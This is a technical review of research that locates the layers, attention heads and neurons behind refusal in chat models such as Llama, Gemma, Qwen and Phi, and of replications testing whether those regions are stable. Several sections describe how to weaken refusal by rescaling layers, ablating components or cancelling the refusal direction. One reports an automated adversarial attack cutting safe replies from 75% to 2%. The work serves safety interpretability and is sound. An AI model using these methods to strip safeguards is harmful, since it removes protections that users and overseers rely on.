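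### Where harmful and ordinary prompts diverge

Li, Yao and colleagues put every question into the same plain template, which asks for a response to an instruction and ends with "Response:". The last token, where the model computes the start of its reply, is therefore always a colon, and it enters the first layer as the same vector whether the question is about robbing a bank or the number of days in a year. Any difference that later appears at that position comes from the question.

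The researchers measure how that difference grows:

1. Run 100 ordinary and 100 harmful questions through the model and save the vector at the last token after every layer.
2. Pick two ordinary questions at random and measure the angle between their vectors at each layer.
3. Pick one ordinary and one harmful question and do the same.
4. Repeat the draws 500 times, average the angles, and subtract the ordinary–ordinary average from the ordinary–harmful one.

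If $v^k$ is the last-token vector after layer $k$, $n$ and $n'$ are ordinary questions and $m$ is a harmful one, the gap at that layer is

$$\mathrm{gap}_k = \mathrm{avg}\Big(\angle(v^k_{n}, v^k_{m}) - \angle(v^k_{n}, v^k_{n'})\Big).$$

The ordinary pairs are needed as a baseline because the angle between any two different questions grows as the layers process them. Suppose that after layer 3 two ordinary questions are 20 degrees apart on average, and an ordinary and a harmful one are 21 degrees apart. The gap is 1 degree, so the model has hardly separated the two kinds of question. If the averages after layer 12 are 40 and 60 degrees, the gap is 20 degrees.

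The researchers first plotted cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, and then switched to angles because equal changes in cosine do not correspond to equal changes in angle. A fall in cosine from 0.95 to 0.90 corresponds to a turn of 7.6 degrees, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 corresponds to only 3.3 degrees.

They applied the method to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-chat, Google's gemma-2b-it and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct. In all four, the gap was close to zero over the first few layers, widened at an increasing rate somewhere in the middle, and then levelled off. Pairs of harmful questions stayed close together throughout, which is consistent with each model opening nearly all its refusals with the same few phrases. The base versions of three of the models showed no visible gap, so the researchers concluded that safety training produces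 it.

Harmful questions also differ from ordinary ones in subject and vocabulary, so the gap might reflect topic rather than harm. Li, Yao and colleagues argue that a difference in topic should show up from the earliest layers. That isn't certain, because the last token starts out identical in every prompt, and information about the topic also needs several layers to reach it. A useful control would replace the harmful questions with harmless ones on a single subject, such as cooking, and check whether a gap opens at the same depth.

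The researchers use the gap only as a rough guide to where the safety layers are, because an angle reduces two vectors of thousands of numbers to one number, and the curve averages over many pairs. They start with the band of layers from where the gap appears to where it first levels off, then adjust it using an intervention.

### Moving the edges of the band

The intervention multiplies the weights of every layer in a band by a constant $\alpha$. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a factor above 1 strengthens the layer's contribution and a factor below 1 weakens it. If the layers in the band produce refusals, strengthening them should make the model refuse more.

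When a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, counting the ones it still answers leaves too little room to show whether scaling up one more layer helps. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was inclined to answer 29 of the 520 requests in AdvBench. When the researchers multiplied layers 7 to 12 by 1.2, the number fell to 9, and it stayed at 9 when they added layer 6.

The researchers therefore counted over-refusals, using 721 harmless questions they wrote that contain an alarming verb, such as "How to kill time?" Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 139 of them, Llama-2-7b-chat 169 and Phi-3-mini 270, so the count could rise or fall substantially. Counting also takes little compute, because these models' refusals are recognizable from the first words, and the researchers needed only four to eight tokens of each reply.

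Using a factor above 1 (1.15 for Llama-2-7b-chat), the researchers keep the lower edge of the band where the gap first appeared and move the upper edge until the number of refused questions peaks. They then fix the upper edge there and move the lower edge in the same way.

| Layers strengthened, moving the upper edge | Questions refused | Layers strengthened, moving the lower edge | Questions refused |
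|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| **9–14** | **237** | **6–14** | **297** |
| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

Strengthening layers 9 to 14 raised the count from 169 to 237. Extending the range down to layer 6 raised it to 297, but adding layer 5 as well lowered it to 189. Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that the safety layers of Llama-2-7b-chat are layers 6 to 14.

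They explain the drop as dilution: strengthening a layer that has little to do with safety reduces the relative weight of the layers that do. That may account for the upper edge, where adding layer 15 removed 19 refusals, but it fits the lower edge less naturally. Adding layer 5 alone removed 108 of the 128 extra refusals, although layers 6 to 14 were as strong as before. Every layer in the band receives layer 5's output, so strengthening layer 5 may have disturbed what they receive, which could happen even if layer 5 is relevant to refusal.

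The counts also support the lower edge more firmly than the upper one. A count of 237 refusals out of 721 questions has a sampling error of about 13. The upper edge was set by comparing 237 with 227 and 218, and those differences are not much larger than chance could produce with a new set of questions. The differences should vary somewhat less than the counts themselves, because the bands share the same questions. The drop at the lower edge is far larger than chance would produce.

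The method gave these bands for the four models, counting layers from zero:

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 1.15 |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 1.1 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 0.8 |

"Middle" is a loose description, because in the three 32-layer models the whole band of safety layers lies in the first half. The researchers then froze these layers during further training to see whether the models would keep refusing.

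For Phi-3-mini, the researchers used a factor below 1, which weakens the band, and looked for the fewest refusals instead of the most. Weakening layers 11 to 15 cut refusals from 270 to 149, the lowest count of any band they tried. They then repeated the search with a factor of 1.2, and the same layers gave the most refusals, 368. Strengthening and weakening the layers therefore gave the same edges, which is the best evidence in the paper that the bands are real. Both searches used the same questions, though, so the agreement does not show that other questions would give the same band.

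The factor can be too large or too small. At 1.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered "How to kill time?" with a repeating loop about shooting a smile. That is not surprising if the factor applies to every matrix in a layer. A head's output passes through both a value matrix and an output matrix, so multiplying each by 1.5 makes the output 2.25 times as large before any other effect. Very small factors fail because the counts hardly change from one band to the next.

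The researchers therefore start with a factor of 1 and move away from it in steps of 0.05 until the refusal counts for neighbouring bands have a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20 questions. This rule favours factors at which the edges look sharp. At 1.05, the four upper edges they tried for Llama-2-7b-chat gave 185, 184, 183 and 187 refusals, with the highest count at layer 16. These differences are too small to mean much, but they show that layer 14 stands out as an edge only at a larger factor.

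### What the over-refusal count may miss

Li, Yao and colleagues argue that over-refusal is a side effect of safety training, so the layers that cause a model to refuse harmful requests should also control how often it refuses harmless ones. This is plausible, and the steering results in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* support it to some extent, because steering a model towards one kind of refusal also raised over-refusal. But it is still an assumption. A layer that reacts to the word "kill" in any context would raise the number of harmless requests refused without helping the model detect real danger, and a layer that detects dangerous plans written in mild language would probably not change that number at all.

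Strengthening a layer also tests something different from removing it. The count shows which layers push the model towards refusal when strengthened. A layer that refusal depends on may already contribute as much as it can, so the search would miss it because strengthening it changes nothing.

The search can return only a single band of consecutive layers, and it tests only bands near the starting one. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the results cover ten of the 528 possible bands in the model's 32 layers. The search would miss a second peak at layer 20 or 25.

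Another limitation is that the main experiments used a plain wrapper instead of each of the four models' own chat format. The researchers repeated the angle comparison with each model's default format and found that the gap opened and levelled off at largely the same layers. They don't report repeating the over-refusal counts, which determine the final edges. The wrapper changed the size of Zhou and colleagues' effect by about half, so it could plausibly move an edge by a layer or two.

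A different search for safety layers in Llama-2-7b-chat found an entirely different set. Li, Yao and colleagues describe concurrent work by Zhao and colleagues, who removed layers from a model and called those whose removal most damaged its safety "safety layers". Li, Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to different definitions and methods. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that "the safety layers of Llama-2-7b-chat" refers to different parts of the model in different papers.

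### Repeating the search

Li, Su and colleagues set out three criteria that a "safety region", meaning any set of parameters that supposedly controls a model's safety, ought to meet:

- Reliability: changing the region changes how the model responds to safety-related requests.
- Locality: changing the region leaves the model's other abilities intact.
- Convergent identifiability: different sets of harmful questions lead to the same region.

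Earlier studies had mostly checked reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergent identifiability, which is whether different sets of harmful questions lead to the same region. They should if the region is a property of the model.

The researchers first repeated the angle comparison on the same four models, keeping the original 100 ordinary questions but drawing nine new sets of 100 harmful questions from a public collection called PKU-SafeRLHF-QA. Each new set produced the same three phases as the original, at closely matching layers. The researchers did not vary the ordinary questions, and they judged the match by looking at the curves. Still, ten sets of harmful questions and four models make this a solid replication, and the result agrees with the check Li, Yao and colleagues made with other prompt formats.

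The over-refusal count was harder to repeat. The original researchers had released code, but not the part that detects refusals. Li, Su and colleagues wrote two replacements. One searches for refusal phrases, including those listed in the original paper, and the other asks GPT-4 Turbo to classify each reply as refused, followed or unclear. One of the researchers then labelled 100 replies from each model by hand. Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Against the human labels, GPT-4 Turbo scored between 0.88 and 0.98, and phrase matching scored between 0.70 and 0.93.

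Neither scorer reproduced the original results. For Llama-2-7b-chat, neither arrived at the 169 refusals that Li, Yao and colleagues reported for the unaltered model. That count does not depend on any choice of layers, so the disagreement must come from the questions, the prompt, the way the model generated its replies, or the scoring. An error in the new scoring seems an unlikely cause, because the GPT-4 judge agreed almost perfectly with the human labels on this model (0.98). The replication also reports 731 questions, compared with 721 in the original paper. Ten extra questions would not explain a large difference, but the discrepancy suggests that the two groups may not have used exactly the same file.

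For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the counts differed in size from the published ones. For gemma-2b-it, the curve was too smooth to show a clear upper edge. For Phi-3-mini, weakening the right band should produce the fewest refusals, but the count seemed to reach its minimum only when the band extended to the last layer. Li, Yao and colleagues had reported counts only for upper edges from 13 to 17 for that model, so their results would not have shown a minimum at a higher layer. Weakening more layers may simply make the model refuse fewer questions, in which case the dip at layer 15 would be a local minimum.

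Li, Su and colleagues then used the GPT-4 judge to look for the upper edge again on two new question sets of the same size. They drew both sets from OR-Bench, a benchmark of 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On the new questions, the count for Llama-2-7b-chat had several peaks instead of one, at upper edges of 16, 20, 24 and 29. The original edge was 14. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the peaks were at 13, 16 and 28, and the original edge was 12. For Phi-3-mini, the new questions gave no minimum.

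The method assumes that the count rises while the band takes in safety layers and falls once the band goes past them, so several peaks are a problem. The original definition uses the highest count over all possible upper edges, but the published search for Llama-2-7b-chat stopped at layer 16. Most of the peaks in the replication lie beyond that layer.

The replication also has gaps. It retested only the upper edge, with the lower edge fixed at its starting position, so it offers no evidence on the sharp drop at layer 5 of Llama-2-7b-chat, the clearest edge in the original data. OR-Bench prompts cover ten categories of sensitive topic and are not all questions with one alarming verb, so some of the upper edge's movement may come from the change in question type. The hand labels came from unaltered models, but the search depends on scoring altered ones. Strengthening layers 9 to 29, which make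 up most of the model, may produce text that is hard for a judge to classify.

None of these gaps justifies keeping the original boundaries of the band. If the band were a fixed property of the model, a different set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions should have led to roughly the same layers.

### Rescaling one layer at a time

By then another group had adapted the rescaling test to find a single layer whose vectors they could use to identify and remove training examples that look harmless but weaken a model's refusals. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) strengthened and weakened each layer separately and did not look for a band of layers.

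For layer $l$, let $c_l^{+}(\alpha)$ be the number of harmless questions the model refuses when the layer's weights grow by a fraction $\alpha$, and $c_l^{-}(\alpha)$ the number when they shrink by the same fraction. The sensitivity of the layer is

$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\, 0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

A layer scores high if strengthening it adds refusals and weakening it removes them. Testing both directions is better than testing one, because a change that merely confuses the model is unlikely to have the opposite effect when reversed. The test used only 110 questions. The highest score, 370 for one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, means a difference of 37 questions at a change of 10%, or 74 at 20%. Beyond 20%, many layers stopped following the pattern, which matches the loops that Li, Yao and colleagues saw at a factor of 1.5.

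| Model | Most sensitive layer | Sensitivity | Band found by Li, Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13 | 370 | 6–12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 310 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18 | 280 | not tested |
| Qwen2 | 25 | 210 | not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 21 | 150 | 11–15 |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 16 | 140 | not tested |

In the two models that both groups studied, the most sensitive layer lies outside the band. The comparison for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is limited because Li, Li and colleagues started at layer 11, having assumed, based on the earlier paper, that the first layers play no part in recognising harm. They therefore tested only layers 11 and 12 of the original band, and the most sensitive layer, 13, is adjacent to it. Still, the earlier search stopped at layer 12 because adding layer 13 lowered the number of refusals, whereas in the later study layer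 13 alone changed that number more than any other layer tested.

The results disagree more clearly for Phi-3-mini, assuming that both groups used the same variant of the model. The test included all of layers 11 to 15, and layer 21 ranked above them. Both results could be correct, because several neighbouring layers might each add a little to refusal while one later layer adds more, and the original search never reached layer 21. A developer who wanted to protect the layers behind refusal in Phi-3-mini would have to choose between layers 11 to 15 and layer 21, or protect all of them.

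The peak for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is consistent with one of the replication's edges, at layer 13, but this agreement is weak evidence because the replication also found edges at layers 16 and 28.

### Overlap among smaller parts

Layers are the coarsest unit that researchers have tried to locate. Li, Su and colleagues ran the same kind of test on methods that select much smaller parts, using ten sets of harmful prompts for each method. SNIP and Wanda, two scores developed for shrinking models, rank individual weights by how much the model's refusals depend on them. SNIP is based on the change in the training loss and Wanda on the change in a layer's output. SafeNeuron removes neurons, which are rows or columns of a weight matrix, to find those that matter for every harmful prompt in the set. NLSR selects weights inside LoRA matrices, small add-on matrices that developers often train in place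 of the full model.

The researchers measured agreement with intersection over union. If $S_0, \dots, S_9$ are the parts a method selects from the ten data sets,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}.$$

A value of 1 means that all ten data sets gave the same parts. The measure is strict because a part counts as shared only if it is in all ten selections, while a part in just one selection still enlarges the union. If each data set gives 100 weights, of which 60 are always the same and 40 appear in no other selection, any two selections have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. The overlap across all ten is 60/460, or 0.13, even though 60% of each selection is the same.

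| Method | What it selects | Overlap across ten data sets | Overlap without the parts used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover the different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different sizes of selection. Li, Su and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate against an ideal of 1, but for the weight-level methods it is far above chance. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.005, and ten would have almost none. SNIP's overlap of 0.29 for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7b-chat, across ten data sets, therefore suggests that the selections share a substantial core of weights, though a large part changes with the data.

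The last column of the table shows the overlap after the researchers ran each method on ordinary instructions and removed the parts that matter for those from every selection. Overlap fell in all cases, and for SafeNeuron it fell from around 0.5 or 0.6 to below 0.2. Removing parts lowers the ratio only if they make up a larger share of the common core than of the union. So the parts selected with all ten data sets are disproportionately ones that the model also uses for ordinary requests, and the parts that serve only safety vary more from one data set to another.

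The result depends on which data sets are used. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nine of the ten data sets came from one collection and were almost identical in meaning, while the tenth came from the original SafeNeuron paper. The overlap, excluding parts used for ordinary tasks, fell by 3.3% when the researchers added one of the nine last, but by 23.7% when they added the original set last. With only the nine similar sets, the overlap could have misleadingly appeared to converge.

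They also built data sets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. The weights that SNIP and Wanda selected overlapped more when two kinds of harm were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28, so the similarity of the prompts explains little of the variation in the neurons it selects.

Li, Su and colleagues present these results as a test of consistency and do not claim that the methods fail in the settings where others found them useful. They suggest that the parts behind refusal may be spread out and depend on the prompt, that they may occupy a rough area without exact boundaries, or that other neurons may take over when a researcher freezes the ones a method has found. For layers, a rough area fits the evidence best, because the angle comparison repeatedly identifies the same part of the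 network, while the edges move with the questions and the scoring.

A newer method of selecting neurons might depend less on any single data set. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) record the maximum activation of every MLP neuron on each harmful or benign prompt, because a single word may reveal the harm and averaging over the whole prompt would dilute that word's effect. In each layer, they train a linear probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, then select the neurons whose probe weights are positive and unusually large for that layer.

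Behrouzi and colleagues take harmful prompts from three collections, which should reduce the influence of any one source. Their method ranks each neuron against others in its own layer, so a layer with large activations cannot dominate the selection. They also test stability directly by varying the probe's random seed and the harmful data set. This design gives some reason to expect a steadier selection than SafeNeuron's, which keeps only neurons that matter for every prompt in the set and so can lose a neuron because of one unusual prompt.

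Even if a probe consistently selected the same neurons, that would not by itself show that a safety layer is stable. The probe finds neurons whose activity correlates with harmful prompts, and the probes that Lee and colleagues trained could still detect such prompts in models that had stopped refusing them. The rescaling experiments are noisier, but they measure how refusal changes when a researcher modifies the model.

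## What do the located heads and layers do?

To refuse a harmful request, a model needs an internal signal that the request is harmful and a process that turns this signal into words such as "I cannot". The probes of Lee and colleagues still detected harmful prompts in models that had stopped refusing them, so the signal can remain without the refusal. Three papers from September and October 2026 try to assign the two steps to particular parts of the model. They agree that attention supplies much of the information about harm, but disagree on whether attention heads or MLPs then contribute more to producing the refusal.

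Researchers also disagree about whether safety training teaches a model to recognise harm or only to act on it. Most of this disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things. Models seem to learn to recognise harm mostly in pre-training, and safety training seems to connect that recognition to refusal.

### Heads that attend to the harmful word

Chu and colleagues built 51 pairs of prompts like the "bomb" and "model" pair, equal in length and nearly identical in wording. They measure how much attention each head pays from the last token of the prompt to the word that differs. For a head $h$, the detection score is

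$$D_h = \mathrm{avg}_{\text{pairs}}\Big(a_h^{\text{harmful}}(\text{last}\to w) - a_h^{\text{harmless}}(\text{last}\to w)\Big),$$

where $w$ is the position of the differing word and $a_h$ is the head's attention weight. Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its attention on "bomb" and 0.05 on "model". Its score for that pair is 0.25. A head that puts 0.30 on whatever noun fills the slot scores zero, so the subtraction removes heads that merely follow the grammar of the sentence. The highest-scoring heads, which the researchers call harmful detection heads, lie mostly in the early and middle layers.

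The score is only correlational, because it records where a head attends and not what it copies from there. It also relies on a single word conveying the harm. A question about entering a neighbour's house while the family is away may contain no alarming word, so heads that matter for such requests could score low.

### Heads and neurons that push towards refusal

For the later step, Chu and colleagues compare the model's replies. They average the residual stream over all the tokens of each reply and take the difference between the refusals and the helpful answers:

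$$d_l = \mathrm{avg}_{\text{pairs}}\big(\bar r_l(y_{\text{harmful}}) - \bar r_l(y_{\text{harmless}})\big).$$

Here $\bar r_l(y)$ is the average vector after layer $l$ while the model writes reply $y$. This refusal direction comes from text in which the model is already refusing, whereas Arditi and colleagues computed theirs from prompts, before the model wrote anything.

A head's score is the projection of its average output $o_h$ onto that direction, $c_h = \mathrm{avg}(o_h \cdot d_l)$, taken over the replies to harmful prompts. A head scores high if it adds a long vector that points the same way as $d_l$, and the highest-scoring heads are the refusal heads. MLP neurons are scored the same way, using the neuron's activation times the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream as its output. The highest-scoring neurons are the safety neurons. To make models safer, the researchers strengthened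 the top 3% of heads of each kind, about 31 of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7b-chat, and the top 1% of neurons.

The score is not divided by the length of $d_l$. Residual vectors usually grow longer with depth, so a late head can outrank an early one that is equally well aligned. The formula may therefore partly explain the finding that refusal heads lie late in the model. Behrouzi and colleagues avoided this problem in their neuron search by ranking neurons within each layer.

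The selections were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the search on random samples of 80% of the pairs. The overlap between samples (intersection over union) was 0.79 to 0.97 for refusal heads and 0.72 to 0.91 for safety neurons, depending on the model. This is a much easier test than the one Li, Su and colleagues set, because any two samples share most of their pairs. It doesn't show that a different set of prompts would give the same heads.

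The researchers also measured how far each group of heads pushed towards refusal at the last prompt token on five kinds of input, to test whether the heads respond to harm or to anything unusual. In each cell, the first figure is for detection heads and the second is for refusal heads.

| Input | Llama-2-7b-chat | Guanaco-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.065 / 0.235 | 0.112 / 0.425 | 0.276 / 0.976 |
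| Harmless requests that look harmful | 0.017 / 0.145 | 0.038 / 0.173 | 0.082 / 0.356 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.006 / 0.117 | 0.010 / 0.084 | 0.019 / −0.054 |
| Difficult exam questions | 0.014 / 0.119 | 0.009 / 0.096 | 0.033 / 0.066 |
| Easy neutral prompts | 0.020 / 0.148 | 0.027 / 0.140 | 0.049 / 0.259 |

Harmful requests give the strongest signal everywhere, and difficulty alone gives almost none. In the Llama-2 column, the refusal heads give no stronger signal on harmless requests that look harmful (0.145) than on neutral ones (0.148). But those harmful-looking requests come from OR-Bench, and Llama-2-7b-chat refused 69.4% of a 1,000-prompt sample from that benchmark, as measured by phrase matching. If both samples are typical of the benchmark, something other than these heads must account for most of the model's over-refusal, at least just before it starts to reply.

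### Does detection drive refusal?

To test whether the groups depend on each other, Chu and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the top 1%, 3% and 5% of detection heads, and separately those of the top 1% to 3% of safety neurons, then measured how strongly the refusal heads still pushed towards refusal. Both cut the refusal heads' output sharply, and zeroing safety neurons cut it more. Zeroing equal numbers of randomly chosen heads or neurons barely changed it in any of six models.

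The random control heads came from the whole model apart from the refusal heads. A head that sits after the refusal heads cannot affect their output at the same token, so some of the random ablations were unlikely to have any effect. Drawing the control heads from the same layers as the detection heads would make the comparison fairer.

Zeroing also cannot show whether the detection heads feed the refusal heads or whether the ablation just disturbs everything downstream. The researchers therefore used activation patching. They ran both prompts of a pair, swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two runs, and measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' output the swap accounted for.

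| Model | Harmless output copied into the harmful run | Harmful output copied into the harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.7% | 18.2% |

Suppose the refusal heads of Llama-2-7b-chat contribute 10 units on a harmful prompt and 2 on a matched harmless prompt, a gap of 8. Copying the harmless detection output into the harmful run removes 30.3% of the gap, lowering the contribution from 10 to about 7.6. Copying the harmful detection output into the harmless run raises the contribution from 2 to about 7.2.

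In five of the six models, swapping the detection heads' outputs changes the refusal heads' outputs to match, in both directions. This is better evidence than the ablation because everything upstream of the detection heads stayed the same, so a cause common to both groups could not have produced the result. A control that swapped the outputs of an equal number of other heads would make the evidence stronger, since many heads carry some information about the word "bomb".

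In every model, adding the harmful signal had a larger effect than removing it. This would be expected if information about harm also reaches the refusal heads by routes other than the detection heads. Those routes would still carry enough for a refusal after the detection heads' contribution was removed, while adding that contribution to a harmless prompt would have a large effect by itself.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the exception. Chu and colleagues note that its gap between harmful and harmless prompts is also much smaller than in the other models, and suggest that its route from detection to refusal is more diffuse or partly bypassed. Another experiment fits that suggestion. The researchers zeroed the top 1% of the whole circuit (detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons together) while an automated attack added adversarial text to the requests. The share of safe replies fell from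 75% to 2% in Llama-3, but only from 54% to 40% in Llama-2. Llama-3 apparently relies heavily on some of these components, but probably not on its detection heads. The experiment had no random control, so general damage may explain part of the fall.

### Where the refusal signal grows

Weng and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of every whole attention part and every whole MLP in 18 chat models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and their base versions, to measure how well each output separates harmful from harmless prompts. Attention outputs separated the prompts better than MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the difference was largest in the early layers. The researchers also probed the residual stream just before and just after each output was added to it. Early attention made the two kinds of prompt easier to separate, while MLPs had no effect or made them slightly harder to separate.

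To measure refusal, they take the residual stream at an intermediate point and pass it through the model's final output step, as though no layers remained. This gives a score $z_v$ for every token. With a set $R$ of tokens typical of refusals and a set $C$ typical of compliance, the evidence for refusal in a vector $x$ is

$$\mathrm{RES}(x) = \log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(x)}.$$

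This is the logarithm of the odds that the next token comes from $R$ rather than $C$. If the value is 2 before an MLP and 3 after it, the MLP has multiplied the odds of refusal by about 2.7. The researchers subtract the change measured on harmless prompts, so a component that raises the odds of refusal by the same factor on every input scores zero.

By this measure, MLPs contributed more than attention in all 18 chat models. In the median chat model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 63.9% of the MLPs' positive contributions, compared with 23.0% in the median base model.

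This way of reading intermediate vectors favours late layers. An early head may set off a refusal by adding a vector that means nothing to the output step until a later MLP transforms it. All the credit then goes to the MLP, even though the refusal would not have happened without the head. To find out how much the MLPs depend on attention, Weng and colleagues used a patching experiment with three conditions:

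1. Run a harmless prompt normally.
2. Run it again with the outputs of selected attention parts copied from a matching harmful prompt.
3. Repeat the second run, but hold selected later MLPs at the outputs they had in the normal run.

If the copied attention works through those MLPs, the third run should look like the first. A reverse experiment copied attention from harmless prompts into harmful ones. The table shows how many of 100 replies changed for four models with reasoning mode off, and each cell lists the three runs in order.

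| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B | 14, 58, 16 | 4, 22, 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11, 39, 14 | 7, 16, 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11, 24, 14 | 8, 10, 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29, 29, 31 | 2, 2, 3 |

The copied attention made Gemma4 refuse 44 more harmless prompts, and holding a few MLPs fixed undid nearly all of this increase. The effect was smaller in Qwen3 and Llama, and the patch barely changed the replies in Qwen3.5.

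Any late intervention might block a change that started earlier, since everything passes through the last layers before the output. A control on separate prompts therefore restored the attention parts of the same late layers instead of the MLPs. Restoring MLPs removed 26.5% of the shift in refusal evidence in Llama-3.1, 79.4% in Qwen3 and 82.8% in Gemma4. Restoring attention removed 19.2% in Gemma4 and made the shift larger in the other two. So the MLPs matter more than the attention beside them. It is less clear which MLPs matter. In Qwen3, a random set of later MLPs blocked about 30% of the shift, while the selected set blocked 65% to 69%. In Gemma4, the random set blocked almost as much as the selected set (84% and 87% in one direction).

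Copying the signal of harm into a harmless prompt changed more replies than removing it from a harmful one, the same asymmetry that Chu and colleagues found inside the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying attention from harmless prompts into harmful ones had no clear effect on refusal evidence, and the same kind of patch moved the refusal heads of Llama-3-8B by only 0.7%. Two groups using different methods thus found that these closely related models still refuse when part of the attention signal about harm is missing.

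### How many components build the refusal direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, ask which parts of a model assemble the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. In each of four models, they choose the layer at which cancelling the direction makes the model give harmful answers most often. They then cancel the direction separately in the output of each earlier attention part and MLP, before that output enters the residual stream.

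Removing all the located heads and layers at once disables refusal. To see how many are needed, the researchers shrink this set one component at a time, always dropping the one that seems to matter least. They stop when dropping another would lower the attack success rate by more than five points.

| Model | Attention parts left | MLPs left | Share of earlier components | Effect retained | Attack success using only the dropped components |
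|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The last column is a control, showing the effect of cancelling the direction in the dropped components. This does very little in Gemma and Phi, even though the dropped components outnumber the remaining ones in all four models. In Qwen3-4B it still produces an attack success rate of 34.6%, so both groups carry a good deal of that model's refusal signal.

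A set of 10 to 13 attention sublayers and MLPs is small compared with the whole model but much larger than a single head, and the method does not separate the heads within an attention sublayer. Because the method starts from the full set, the final set probably also keeps components that only back each other up.

Intervening on the smaller set does less harm to other abilities. In Phi-4-mini, cancelling the direction everywhere lowered the score on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, by 22.4 points. Cancelling it only in the selected components, and only along some of the direction's coordinates, lowered the score by 2.0 points. In the other three models, neither method lowered the score by more than 1.6 points.

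Attention parts made the largest single contributions to the direction in all four models. In Mistral and Qwen3, one early attention part contributed more than many components seven to ten layers closer to the measurement point. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two MLPs in Qwen3 pushed against refusal. Together, the selected components account for only 50% to 63% of the direction. The rest comes from many small contributions that the search dropped.

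Siu and colleagues also report that refusal occupies only about half of the residual stream's coordinates. The 51% to 54% of coordinates with the largest values hold 95% of the direction's squared length, and cancelling along those alone, with the rest masked out, works almost as well as cancelling along all of them. This is weak evidence that refusal is sparse, because in a vector with coordinates drawn at random from a normal distribution, the largest 55% also hold 95% of the squared length. Nearly any direction would look equally sparse. As a control, they rotated the direction at random and found that the masked version no longer affected refusal. But if they left the activations unrotated, as their description suggests, they were steering along an unrelated direction, which should have little effect with or without a mask. There is much better evidence that refusal depends on a small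 set of components.

### Heads or MLPs?

All three papers find that attention carries most of what distinguishes a harmful prompt from a harmless one, and that changing attention early in the network changes refusal later. This fits the earlier work on single heads. Head 26 in layer 2 of Llama-2-7b-chat, which Zhou and colleagues identified, is where one would expect a detection head, while the heads in layers 12 and 16 that Huang and colleagues ranked highest had outputs that aligned with the refusal direction. The two groups may have found early and late parts of the same pathway. Computing a detection score for head 26 would be an easy check.

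The papers differ on which components carry out the later step. Chu and colleagues place attention heads last, after MLP neurons that strengthen the signal. Weng and colleagues place MLPs last and give attention only a small role in producing the refusal. Siu and colleagues find that attention makes the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction, while the contributions from MLPs are diffuse.

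Part of the disagreement comes from where each group looked. Siu and colleagues studied only components before one chosen layer, which their percentages place at 13 to 19, roughly the middle of each model. Their search therefore excluded the late MLPs that dominate Weng and colleagues' measurements. The direction at that depth may also have more to do with recognising harm than with writing a refusal, in which case both papers would predict large contributions from attention.

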